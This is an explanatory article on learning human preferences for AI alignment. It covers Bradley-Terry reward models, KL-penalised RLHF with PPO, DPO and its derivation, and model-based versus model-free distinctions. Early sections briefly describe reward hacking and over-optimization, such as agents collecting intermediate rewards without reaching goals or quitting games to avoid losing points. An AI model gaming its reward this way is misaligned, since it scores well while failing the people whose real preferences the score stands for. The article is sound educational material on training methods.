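# Model-based and model-free approaches to learning human preferences for AI alignment

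## Background on policies, rewards and preference comparisons

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems to behave as people want. The system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour, and nobody has to write the goal down in advance. Model-based approaches first learn an explicit model, such as one of what people prefer or how the world responds to an action, and then use it to choose actions. Model-free approaches use the feedback to adjust the system's behaviour directly. Developers of chatbots and robots use both approaches. Both draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a score for them.

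### Policies

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a simple one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions, where a state is the situation in which the system has to act. A robot's policy turns sensor readings, such as joint angles or camera images, into motor commands. Each command changes the robot's situation and therefore its next readings. Researchers call the resulting sequence of states and actions a trajectory.

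A language model is a policy too. It writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x) for a policy π, a prompt x and a response y. Preference training commonly treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at OpenAI that used this setup. The model received a customer's prompt, wrote one response and got one score for it, which ended the episode.

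### Rewards, and why people compare behaviours instead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The system then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often giving later rewards less weight. This works well in a video game, where the score is already a reward, but badly in tasks where nobody can write a formula for success.

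*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks that are hard to write a reward function for. The function would have to compute from the robot's sensor data whether the task was done properly. A designer can write a rough version, but a system that maximises it often behaves in ways that score well but that nobody wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from earlier research, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

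The difficulty is even clearer with text. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, presents two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer that a program could check, though a reader can still pick one.

People could also show the system what to do, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a gait for a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, even though they can quite easily recognise a good gait. They could instead give numerical scores as the system acts. Christiano and colleagues ruled that out because the reinforcement learning systems they had in mind needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take people too long to score. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much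 more easily than consistent scores. So they showed raters two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and pairs they could not compare were dropped. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer.

Comparisons work better than numerical scores on some tasks but not all. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their system on true numerical scores and another on comparisons. The version trained on comparisons did much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there. On Atari games, neither version was consistently better.

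For language models, the comparisons often come from rankings. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked them to rank these from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The judgements are noisy, and the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

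### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a system needs some assumption about how a person's choices relate to how good the options are. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r, a single number, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

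P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any reward gap into a probability between 0 and 1. With no gap, the person is as likely to choose one response as the other. With a gap of 1, the person chooses the higher-reward response 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. As Christiano and colleagues point out, Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

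The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predictions, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

In practice researchers run the model backwards. They know who chose what, and want the rewards. They train a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a number, and they adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, this means making the following quantity small:

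loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

If the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the order is reversed, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the correct order. The finished network is a reward model, a separately trained function that scores behaviour by how much people would prefer it. Because it can score responses that no person has seen, a modest number of human judgements can guide a very large amount of training.

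The assumption is convenient but not quite true. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two clips grows, but real raters occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. A single number per response also cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift while they work through a long batch of examples, and that a single score at best compresses a judgement with many dimensions.

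### Reward with a limit on drift

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as high as it can. Language model developers usually add a restraint, and maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, the starting model that π is meant to stay close to. Ouyang and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the reference, after training it to imitate responses written by their labellers. The expected reward is an average over prompts and the current policy's responses to them.

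KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. It can be estimated by drawing responses from the current policy, dividing each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Dropping some of the reference's behaviour raises it much less than taking up behaviour that the reference almost never produced. If the reference gives two responses half the time each and the policy always gives one of them, the divergence is 0.69. If the policy always gives a response that the reference would produce once in a million times, it is 13.8.

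The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for departing from the reference. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less use it makes of people's preferences. Take a prompt with two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, whose rewards differ by 1. With β at 10, the policy that maximises the objective gives the better response 52% of the time, barely more than the reference's 50%. With β at 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it does so practically always, because the reward then determines nearly everything.

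The penalty limits optimization because the reward is only an estimate, which a network has learned from a limited set of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce over-optimization, in which raising the learned score further makes behaviour worse by people's real preferences.

### Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning

The terms "model-based" and "model-free" predate this work on preferences. They have a fairly precise meaning in reinforcement learning, where the model is a model of the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues describe model-based methods as those that learn which states and rewards follow from actions, then use that knowledge to find a good policy. Model-free methods look for a good policy, or estimate each action's long-term reward, without learning to predict how the environment will change.

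Psychologists use the same distinction for people. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on food choice, gives the example of someone who stops at the same coffee shop on the way to work every day. The person repeats the stop out of habit, with little thought, because it has been rewarding before. This is model-free behaviour. If the shop is closed for maintenance one morning, the person has to work out what else would lead to coffee, such as making it at home. This is model-based behaviour, which requires a mental map of which actions lead to which outcomes.

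Model-based learning makes behaviour more flexible than model-free learning does, but it takes more effort. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes it as mentally simulating the consequences of different actions, and attributes its flexibility to the model's ability to take in new information without extensive experience. For example, a model-based learner can change plans after reading one notice that a shop is closed, while a purely model-free learner would have to turn up at the closed shop, probably several times, before the habit of going there weakened.

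Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the model-free algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their language models against a reward model. It samples responses from the current policy, makes those that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, and keeps each change small. It uses only on-policy data, meaning data sampled from the current policy, whereas off-policy algorithms can also reuse older experience.

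PPO does not need a predictor of the environment, and in this kind of language model training there is almost no environment to predict, because the episode ends once the response is written. But the training does depend on a learned model of human preferences, which is why alignment researchers disagree over the word "model".

### A short history

The first systematic attempts to learn a reward function from people used demonstrations rather than comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in an influential paper in 2000, an algorithm infers the reward a person was pursuing from how they acted. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward function, that good demonstrations are not always available, and that a system trained on them has difficulty doing better than the demonstrator. They add that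 people often behave differently from how they would like a machine to behave.

Another early line of work let a human trainer reward the system as it acted. The best-known example is TAMER, from W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009. Preference-based reinforcement learning followed in 2011, when two groups, Riad Akrour's and Weiwei Cheng's, independently proposed learning from qualitative judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one". The early systems were small. Akrour's group, for example, worked with simple control problems and described the behaviour to the learner through hand-coded features.

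Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. In their system, a policy trained in a simulator while people compared clips of its behaviour and a reward model learned from those comparisons. The reward model then supplied the scores for the policy's further training. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

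In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task for which nobody had a reward function. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time. The researchers gave them themselves, but for most of the other robot tasks they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

Over the next few years several groups applied the method to text, especially summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then extended it to instructions of every kind. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's own. The researchers used this data to train InstructGPT, first by imitation of the examples, then by reward modelling and PPO. The labellers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3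 at about the same rate, so the system had not merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard part of building chat models. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers had long known how to train a policy on human feedback without first training a reward model, but hardly anyone did so until researchers working on language models took a renewed interest in the approach. The best-known method from that work is direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023.

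## Three things an alignment method can model

An alignment method can learn a model of what people prefer, of how the environment responds to actions, or of how a person behaves. A household robot that brings its owner tea can use a model of preferences to work out that its owner prefers hot tea to cold and a dry carpet to a wet one. It can use a model of the environment to predict that a full cup will spill on a fast turn, and a model of the person to predict that the owner will step aside in the hallway. Researchers have called methods "model-based" for having any one of these models, and a method can have one without the others.

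### What each model contains

In reinforcement learning, "model" usually means a model of the environment, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides algorithms first by whether they use one. A system does not always have to learn this model. A chess program starts with the rules of chess, which determine what each move does to the board. Language models are in a similar position while they write, since adding a token produces the same text with that token at the end. They would only have to predict what a user or a web page sends back.

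*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which a model includes both the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. By that definition, a method that learns only a reward function has learned one of the model's two parts.

Preferences can be modelled without a reward function. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes utility functions, which give each behaviour a number, from preference relations, which only predict which of two options a person would choose. A system can act on a preference relation by comparing every pair of available actions and taking the one predicted to win the most comparisons. A preference relation can also represent circular preferences, which a single number per option cannot. The survey also covers algorithms that learn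 a policy directly from comparisons, and treats knowledge of the environment as a separate design choice.

Some models of the person predict what someone will do next. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) point out that a robot working around people has to deal with them as part of its world. A self-driving car could fit a neural network to records of how drivers respond to other cars, treating the driver as a black box. Alternatively, it could assume that drivers pursue goals of their own, such as making progress without a collision, and estimate how much weight they give to each. Swamy and colleagues call this second kind of model a theory of mind, a term from psychology.

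Other models of the person describe how people give feedback, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) analyses three possible models of how people judge clips of behaviour. Under the partial return model, people add up the reward earned within each clip. Under the regret model, they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Under the third model, they judge how much the expected return changes over each clip.

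Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, and a person compares a clip of it walking towards the door with one of it walking away. Neither clip contains any reward, so the partial return model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer to the door. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) use a similar example in *RoDiF* to argue that reward within a clip poorly explains how people choose.

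The difference matters because it changes what a system learns from the same training procedure. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) puts partial return and regret into one general model, which with the logistic function σ reads:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(sum of g over clip 1 − sum of g over clip 2)

If people judge by partial return, the function g that explains their choices is the reward. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best available action. For any other action it is negative, and its size is the amount of long-term reward that the action gives up. A researcher who assumes partial return will call the learned g a reward model in either case.

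### Every combination exists

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) compares algorithms for small problems whose states and actions can all be listed. P2R-Q infers a reward from comparisons without modeling the environment, PEPS models the environment without inferring a reward, and BSAD, the paper's own algorithm, does neither.

BSAD works backwards from the last step of a task. In each state it compares two actions, following each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. A person sees two batches of the resulting trajectories and picks the batch that is better on average. Once one action in every state has beaten all the others with enough confidence, the algorithm moves to the previous step. It never estimates an action's numerical value or where the action leads. This saves memory, because BSAD's storage grows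 in proportion to the number of states, while PEPS's grows with the square of that number. For 100 states and 5 actions, Zhang and colleagues' formulas give roughly 250,000 entries for PEPS and 2,500 for BSAD.

*LEASE* (2024) works from a fixed dataset and learns both a reward function and a transition model. It fits the reward function to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and separately fits the transition model to predict a range of likely next states. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) also learns both kinds of model.

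Like P2R-Q, two-stage RLHF combines a learned model of preferences with model-free reinforcement learning. After learning the preference model, it usually trains the policy with PPO, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes as the most common algorithm for use with learned reward models. Someone who contrasts two-stage RLHF with DPO may call it model-based because it has a reward model, but it is model-free by the standard definition in reinforcement learning.

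Paper titles show the same conflict. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) present an algorithm that estimates a person's utility function from comparisons and then uses it to improve the policy. They call it model-free because it needs no knowledge of how the environment changes. Zhang and colleagues also call BSAD model-free in this sense, and add "without reward inference" to indicate that it has no model of preferences either.

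### Three tests for an explicit preference model

It is fairly easy to tell whether a method models the environment, but harder to tell whether it explicitly models human preferences, because any policy trained on human judgements reflects those preferences somehow. Three practical tests help.

A model passes the scoring test if it can meaningfully score behaviour that the policy would never produce. A reward model passes because it accepts any response, including one written by a person or a different system. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues count this as an advantage of learning a utility function. A policy's probabilities are a poor substitute for such scores. A chatbot that answers politely in English may give equally tiny probabilities to a brilliant answer in Latin and an insult in English, although people would rate them very differently. The test does not measure how accurate the scores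 are on unfamiliar behaviour.

A model passes the freezing test if it can stay fixed while the policy changes. The reward model can stay frozen during PPO training, so a given response gets the same score throughout. Kaufmann and colleagues say that one benefit of training the reward model separately is that it can be evaluated in isolation. Christiano and colleagues kept updating their reward model as the policy learned, but their system also passes because they could have stopped updating it at any point and continued training the policy.

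The replacement test is whether developers can swap the model for another without training everything from the start. If they discover that a reward model favours long answers, they can fit a new one to better comparisons and continue training the existing policy with the new scores. A chatbot that has learned to write long answers by imitating them has no such component to replace, because the habit is spread over the same parameters as its grammar and its knowledge of geography. More training may change the habit, but it does so by changing the policy itself.

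An alignment method can also model the environment, and that model can be reused when a person wants something different. For example, a robot that can predict where a cup will slide can use the same predictor when its owner wants something new done with the cup.

### The main methods compared

The table shows what each main method models. The last column marks where a method assumes a model of the person instead of learning one, since an assumption about people is a model only in a weak sense.

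| Method | Preferences | Environment | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | None | None separate from the policy, which predicts the demonstrator's actions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward function inferred from demonstrations | Classically required, either known or estimated | Assumed: acts well by their own reward |
| Two-stage RLHF | Separate reward model | Usually none | Assumed: Bradley-Terry choices |
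| DPO | Implicit in the policy | None | Assumed: Bradley-Terry choices |
| Direct preference-based policy optimization in control tasks | Separate predictor of which clip a person prefers | None | The same predictor |
| Preference learning with learned dynamics | Separate reward function | Learned | Assumed: Bradley-Terry choices |
| Assistance games | Estimate of the person's reward, revised during the task | Required, either known or learned | Explicit account of how the person acts |

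Imitation is a borderline case. A policy trained to copy demonstrations predicts what the demonstrator would do, and the system acts on that prediction. One could call the policy a model of only the person, but it has no separate part that developers could use for another purpose.

Classic inverse reinforcement learning has to model all three. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy does better than the alternatives, so it has to work out which states each alternative would lead to. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann avoid this step by comparing recorded trajectories, whose states are already known. Assistance games, which treat the task as a game between a person who knows the goal and a system that does not, also model all three.

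The fifth row is the most awkward. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) used simulated robots and between 100 and 500 human comparisons per task. They first trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, with a penalty that pushed it towards a tie when the clips overlapped almost entirely. The network then labelled pairs from a much larger collection of clips that no person had judged. They used these labels to train the policy to act more like the preferred clip in each pair than like the rejected one. In an example with a simulated walking robot, plain imitation copied both the good and the bad behaviour in the data, while their method avoided copying the bad behaviour.

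An and colleagues are right that their method uses no reward model, since the predictor does not score individual clips. But the predictor can compare clips that the policy would never produce, it stays fixed while the policy trains, and developers could replace it and continue training the policy. It therefore passes all three tests, at least if comparing counts as scoring. The method explicitly models preferences as a preference relation.

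### Hard cases

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that DPO avoids an "explicit, standalone reward model", but their subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The secret reward is the implicit reward, which one can compute from the policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

implicit reward = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO trains the policy to make the implicit reward higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones. This reward can pass the scoring test, even though it is computed only from the probabilities of the policy and the reference, because it depends on their ratio. If the reference gives a response a probability of one in a trillion and the trained policy raises that to one in a hundred billion, the policy will still almost never write the response. But the ratio is ten, so the implicit reward is clearly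 positive.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a correct route, and the rejected response was an incorrect one. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same small language model on the same data. On new examples, the implicit reward model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. But the policy that defines the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

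They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When β and δ are both 1, that factor is about 2.7. A policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly could then perfectly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones while still having less than a three-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer itself.

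DPO does worse on the other tests. Its implicit reward changes with every training step because the policy that defines it changes, and developers cannot replace the reward while keeping the policy. After training, however, they can save a copy of the policy along with the reference and use the pair to score another model's responses. The saved copy stays fixed while the other model trains, and developers can replace it at will, so the same network now serves as an explicit preference model.

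Picking the best of many samples requires no policy training. The system draws perhaps 16 responses from a language model, scores each with a reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. The reward model easily passes every test, and replacing it takes effect with the next prompt. But the system can only choose among responses that the policy produces. If one response in ten is good, 16 samples include at least one good response 81% of the time, but if one in a million is good, they almost never do. An explicit model of preferences can therefore recognize good responses that the system will almost never produce.

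A value function estimates the total future reward from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation, if the system follows a certain policy from then on. It mixes all the ingredients together. A low value for a robot at the top of a staircase may mean that people dislike having it there, that the floor is slippery, or that the current policy is clumsy. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, give the formula for getting the reward back out:

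reward of an action = value of the action − γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), an action that has a value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9 has a reward of 1. If the policy then improves so that the next state is worth 12, the action's value rises to 13 while its reward stays at 1.

For a fixed policy, each reward function therefore corresponds to exactly one value function, and Hejna and Sadigh conclude that there is no need to learn both. Their method fits a value function to comparisons by substituting the right-hand side of this formula for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. For single-action tasks, the method reduces to DPO. The value function can score actions that the policy would not take, so it passes the scoring test. It generally fails the freezing test, because its values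 become outdated when the policy changes. Developers also cannot replace only the preferences in it, because separating them from the rest requires the policy and a prediction of the next state.

In practice the failure can be mild. Nikulkov trained reward models to predict, after every token, the final score of the whole response. That prediction depends on which policy writes the rest of the text, so in theory it should become less accurate as the policy learns, but a frozen copy worked well as the value function in PPO training. Using one network as both reward model and value function cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, without reducing the quality of the resulting language model. Ordinary reward models could not serve as the value function, because nobody trains them to score unfinished text. Given only the first halves of two responses, they picked the better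 response between 48% and 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of Nikulkov's models.

Human feedback can resemble either a reward or a value. Kaufmann and colleagues note that TAMER treats a trainer's rewards as the long-term values of actions under the best policy. A later system, COACH, treats them as advantages under the current policy, so an action that earned praise early in training may earn none once the system has improved. Vatsa and colleagues, who adapt DPO to robots, derive a version in which the logarithm of the probability ratio represents an action's long-term value, so calling it an "implicit reward" would be misleading.

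The last hard case is a policy that represents preferences internally although nobody trained a separate scorer. Swamy and colleagues describe a model-free system as one that implicitly learns what it needs to know about the world, and presumably the same can happen with preferences. A chatbot's network may contain a signal that tracks how much people would like a planned answer. As long as nobody can find this signal, it fails all three tests in practice, because developers cannot apply it to other behaviour, keep it fixed during training or replace it.

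An easier way to get judgements out of such a network is to ask for them. Razin and colleagues describe a type of reward model that prompts a language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. An ordinary chatbot can score another system's responses this way without any training as a scorer. It can stay fixed while the other system learns, and if it grades by written criteria, developers can change the preferences by editing those criteria.

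The two approaches therefore differ in which parts developers train separately and which they use separately, and the difference is a matter of degree. The same system can even be model-based during training and model-free in use. A chatbot trained with PPO depends on an explicit reward model during training, but its users normally get only the policy. With best-of-many sampling, the reward model helps choose every answer users see.

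## From comparisons to a policy, with and without a reward model

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both learn from prompts with two responses each and a record of which response a person preferred. They also share an objective, the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. Two-stage RLHF trains a reward model and then searches for a good policy by trial and error. DPO solves for the optimal policy algebraically, which leaves a single loss function to minimize.

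### Two-stage RLHF, step by step

The procedure begins with a language model already trained to imitate good responses, which serves as the reference policy. It writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one.

The developers then fit the reward model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers often start with a copy of the reference policy and add a layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, so the reward model begins with what the language model has learned about text. They train it on the comparisons with the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry formula and then usually freeze it.

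The policy starts as another copy of the reference. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out its training as a loop. The policy samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the program subtracts a penalty for drift:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Averaged over the policy's responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. If β is 0.1 and a response scores 1.5, the penalty is only 0.07 when the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write that response, but 1.38, nearly the whole score, when the policy is a million times as likely.

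The policy chooses discrete tokens, so no smooth function connects its parameters to the score, and the score alone does not show how to change them. The second stage therefore needs reinforcement learning. PPO trains another network, the critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished response. Comparing these predictions with the actual score shows which tokens helped. PPO adjusts the tokens' probabilities accordingly, but its objective does not reward moving a probability beyond a narrow band, for example 20% either side of its value at sampling. The policy then samples new responses, and the process repeats.

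Some newer algorithms don't use the critic. RLOO samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last score is 4 above the average of the others, so training makes that response more probable. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores.

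### The DPO derivation

For any reward function r, the shared objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by the normalizing term Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

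One can check the solution by solving this formula for r and putting the result into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not easily build a policy from it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ responses of just ten tokens.

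Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The other term still contains Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

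loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the same loss used to fit a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the reward model's score. Ordinary supervised learning can minimize it on a fixed dataset.

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each step raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs where the implicit reward is more wrong. A pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if the preferred response's is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

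DPO thus needs no reward model or critic to be trained, and its training loop has no sampling, scoring or reinforcement learning. It still uses the comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference model. Developers often reuse a public dataset of comparisons, and its responses may come from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a substitute reference model to imitate the preferred responses.

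### One example through both methods

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

With enough comparisons of all three pairs, a reward model learns that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and C's is 1 higher than B's. The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. PPO would approach these probabilities by sampling responses and adjusting the policy.

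DPO arrives at the same probabilities without scoring the responses. The logarithms of their ratios to the reference probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is below the true reward by log Z, which is 1.03, so neighbouring values again differ by 1. With these differences, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts exactly how often people choose each response, so the DPO loss is at its minimum.

Without C in the comparisons, people still choose B over A 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. To match that gap, the policy must make B about 1.63 times as probable as A (0.3/0.5 multiplied by e). The DPO loss does not depend on C, so it is equally low for every policy with that ratio. Each is also the policy that RLHF would produce if the reward model gave C a particular score. The table shows three of them, with rounded probabilities.

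| Policy | A | B | C | Score for C that leads RLHF to it (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C stays at its reference probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Best policy for the true rewards | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2 |
| C takes over | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 4.1 |

The reward model is also trained without comparisons involving C, but it still gives C a score and can draw on what it learned from other prompts. If that score is close to 2, the reward and the drift penalty together rule out the policy that gives C a 90% probability. If the model wrongly scores C at 4.1, RLHF produces that policy too. A separate reward model helps here only if it scores unfamiliar responses fairly accurately.

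Writing C too often does limited harm in this example because C is the best response, but the DPO loss would be the same if C were an insult.

### Why DPO can have more solutions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove more generally that RLHF's solutions are a strict subset of DPO's. Every policy that is optimal for a reward model with the best possible fit to the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model.

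Their counterexample also has three responses, but the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison, response 1 beats response 2. Any policy that gives response 2 zero probability and response 1 a positive probability minimises the DPO loss, including one with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. RLHF cannot produce that policy because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves response 3 at zero.

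The strict part of the result depends on that zero. In the A-B-C example, the reference gives C a probability of 0.2, and every DPO solution is optimal for some score of C, so the two sets of solutions are identical. Real language models are closer to this case because they give almost every text a tiny probability. The issue for them is which of the many solutions training finds.

RLHF computes the drift penalty on responses that the policy has just written, so if C becomes common, it appears in the samples and the penalty lowers the score. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the two responses in each recorded pair, so it does not penalize drift towards any other response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the penalty explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO, where it holds only at the ideal solution and not during training.

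*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the policy that RLHF aims for has a divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference. DPO has no such limit, even if its implicit rewards are almost perfect for the responses that the reference produces. In the paper's proof, these implicit rewards are all slightly too low. The policy therefore gives those responses slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to a response that the reference never produces, which makes the divergence infinite.

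The limit gives less protection in practice as β gets smaller. With scores between −2 and 2 and β at 1, RLHF can make a response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as it was, so a one-in-a-million response stays rare. With β at 0.1, the maximum factor is e⁴⁰, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, leaving many pairs out of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about such responses, but PPO's drift penalty kept their probabilities low.

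Real datasets constrain the policy even less than the A-B-C example does, because usually only one person judges each pair. Nothing in the data then suggests that 27% of people would have chosen the other response, and the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the loss is at its minimum when all rejected responses have zero probability and every preferred response has some. The remaining probability can go to any response that nobody rejected.

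The preferred response can also become less probable. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that each comparison involves two unknown probabilities but constrains only their ratio, so both can fall towards zero as long as the ratio is right. Several groups have seen preferred responses lose probability during DPO training. This is not always bad, since both responses in a comparison may be poor. Song and colleagues give an example in which the responses share features, and DPO correctly shifts probability from both compared responses to a better one outside the data.

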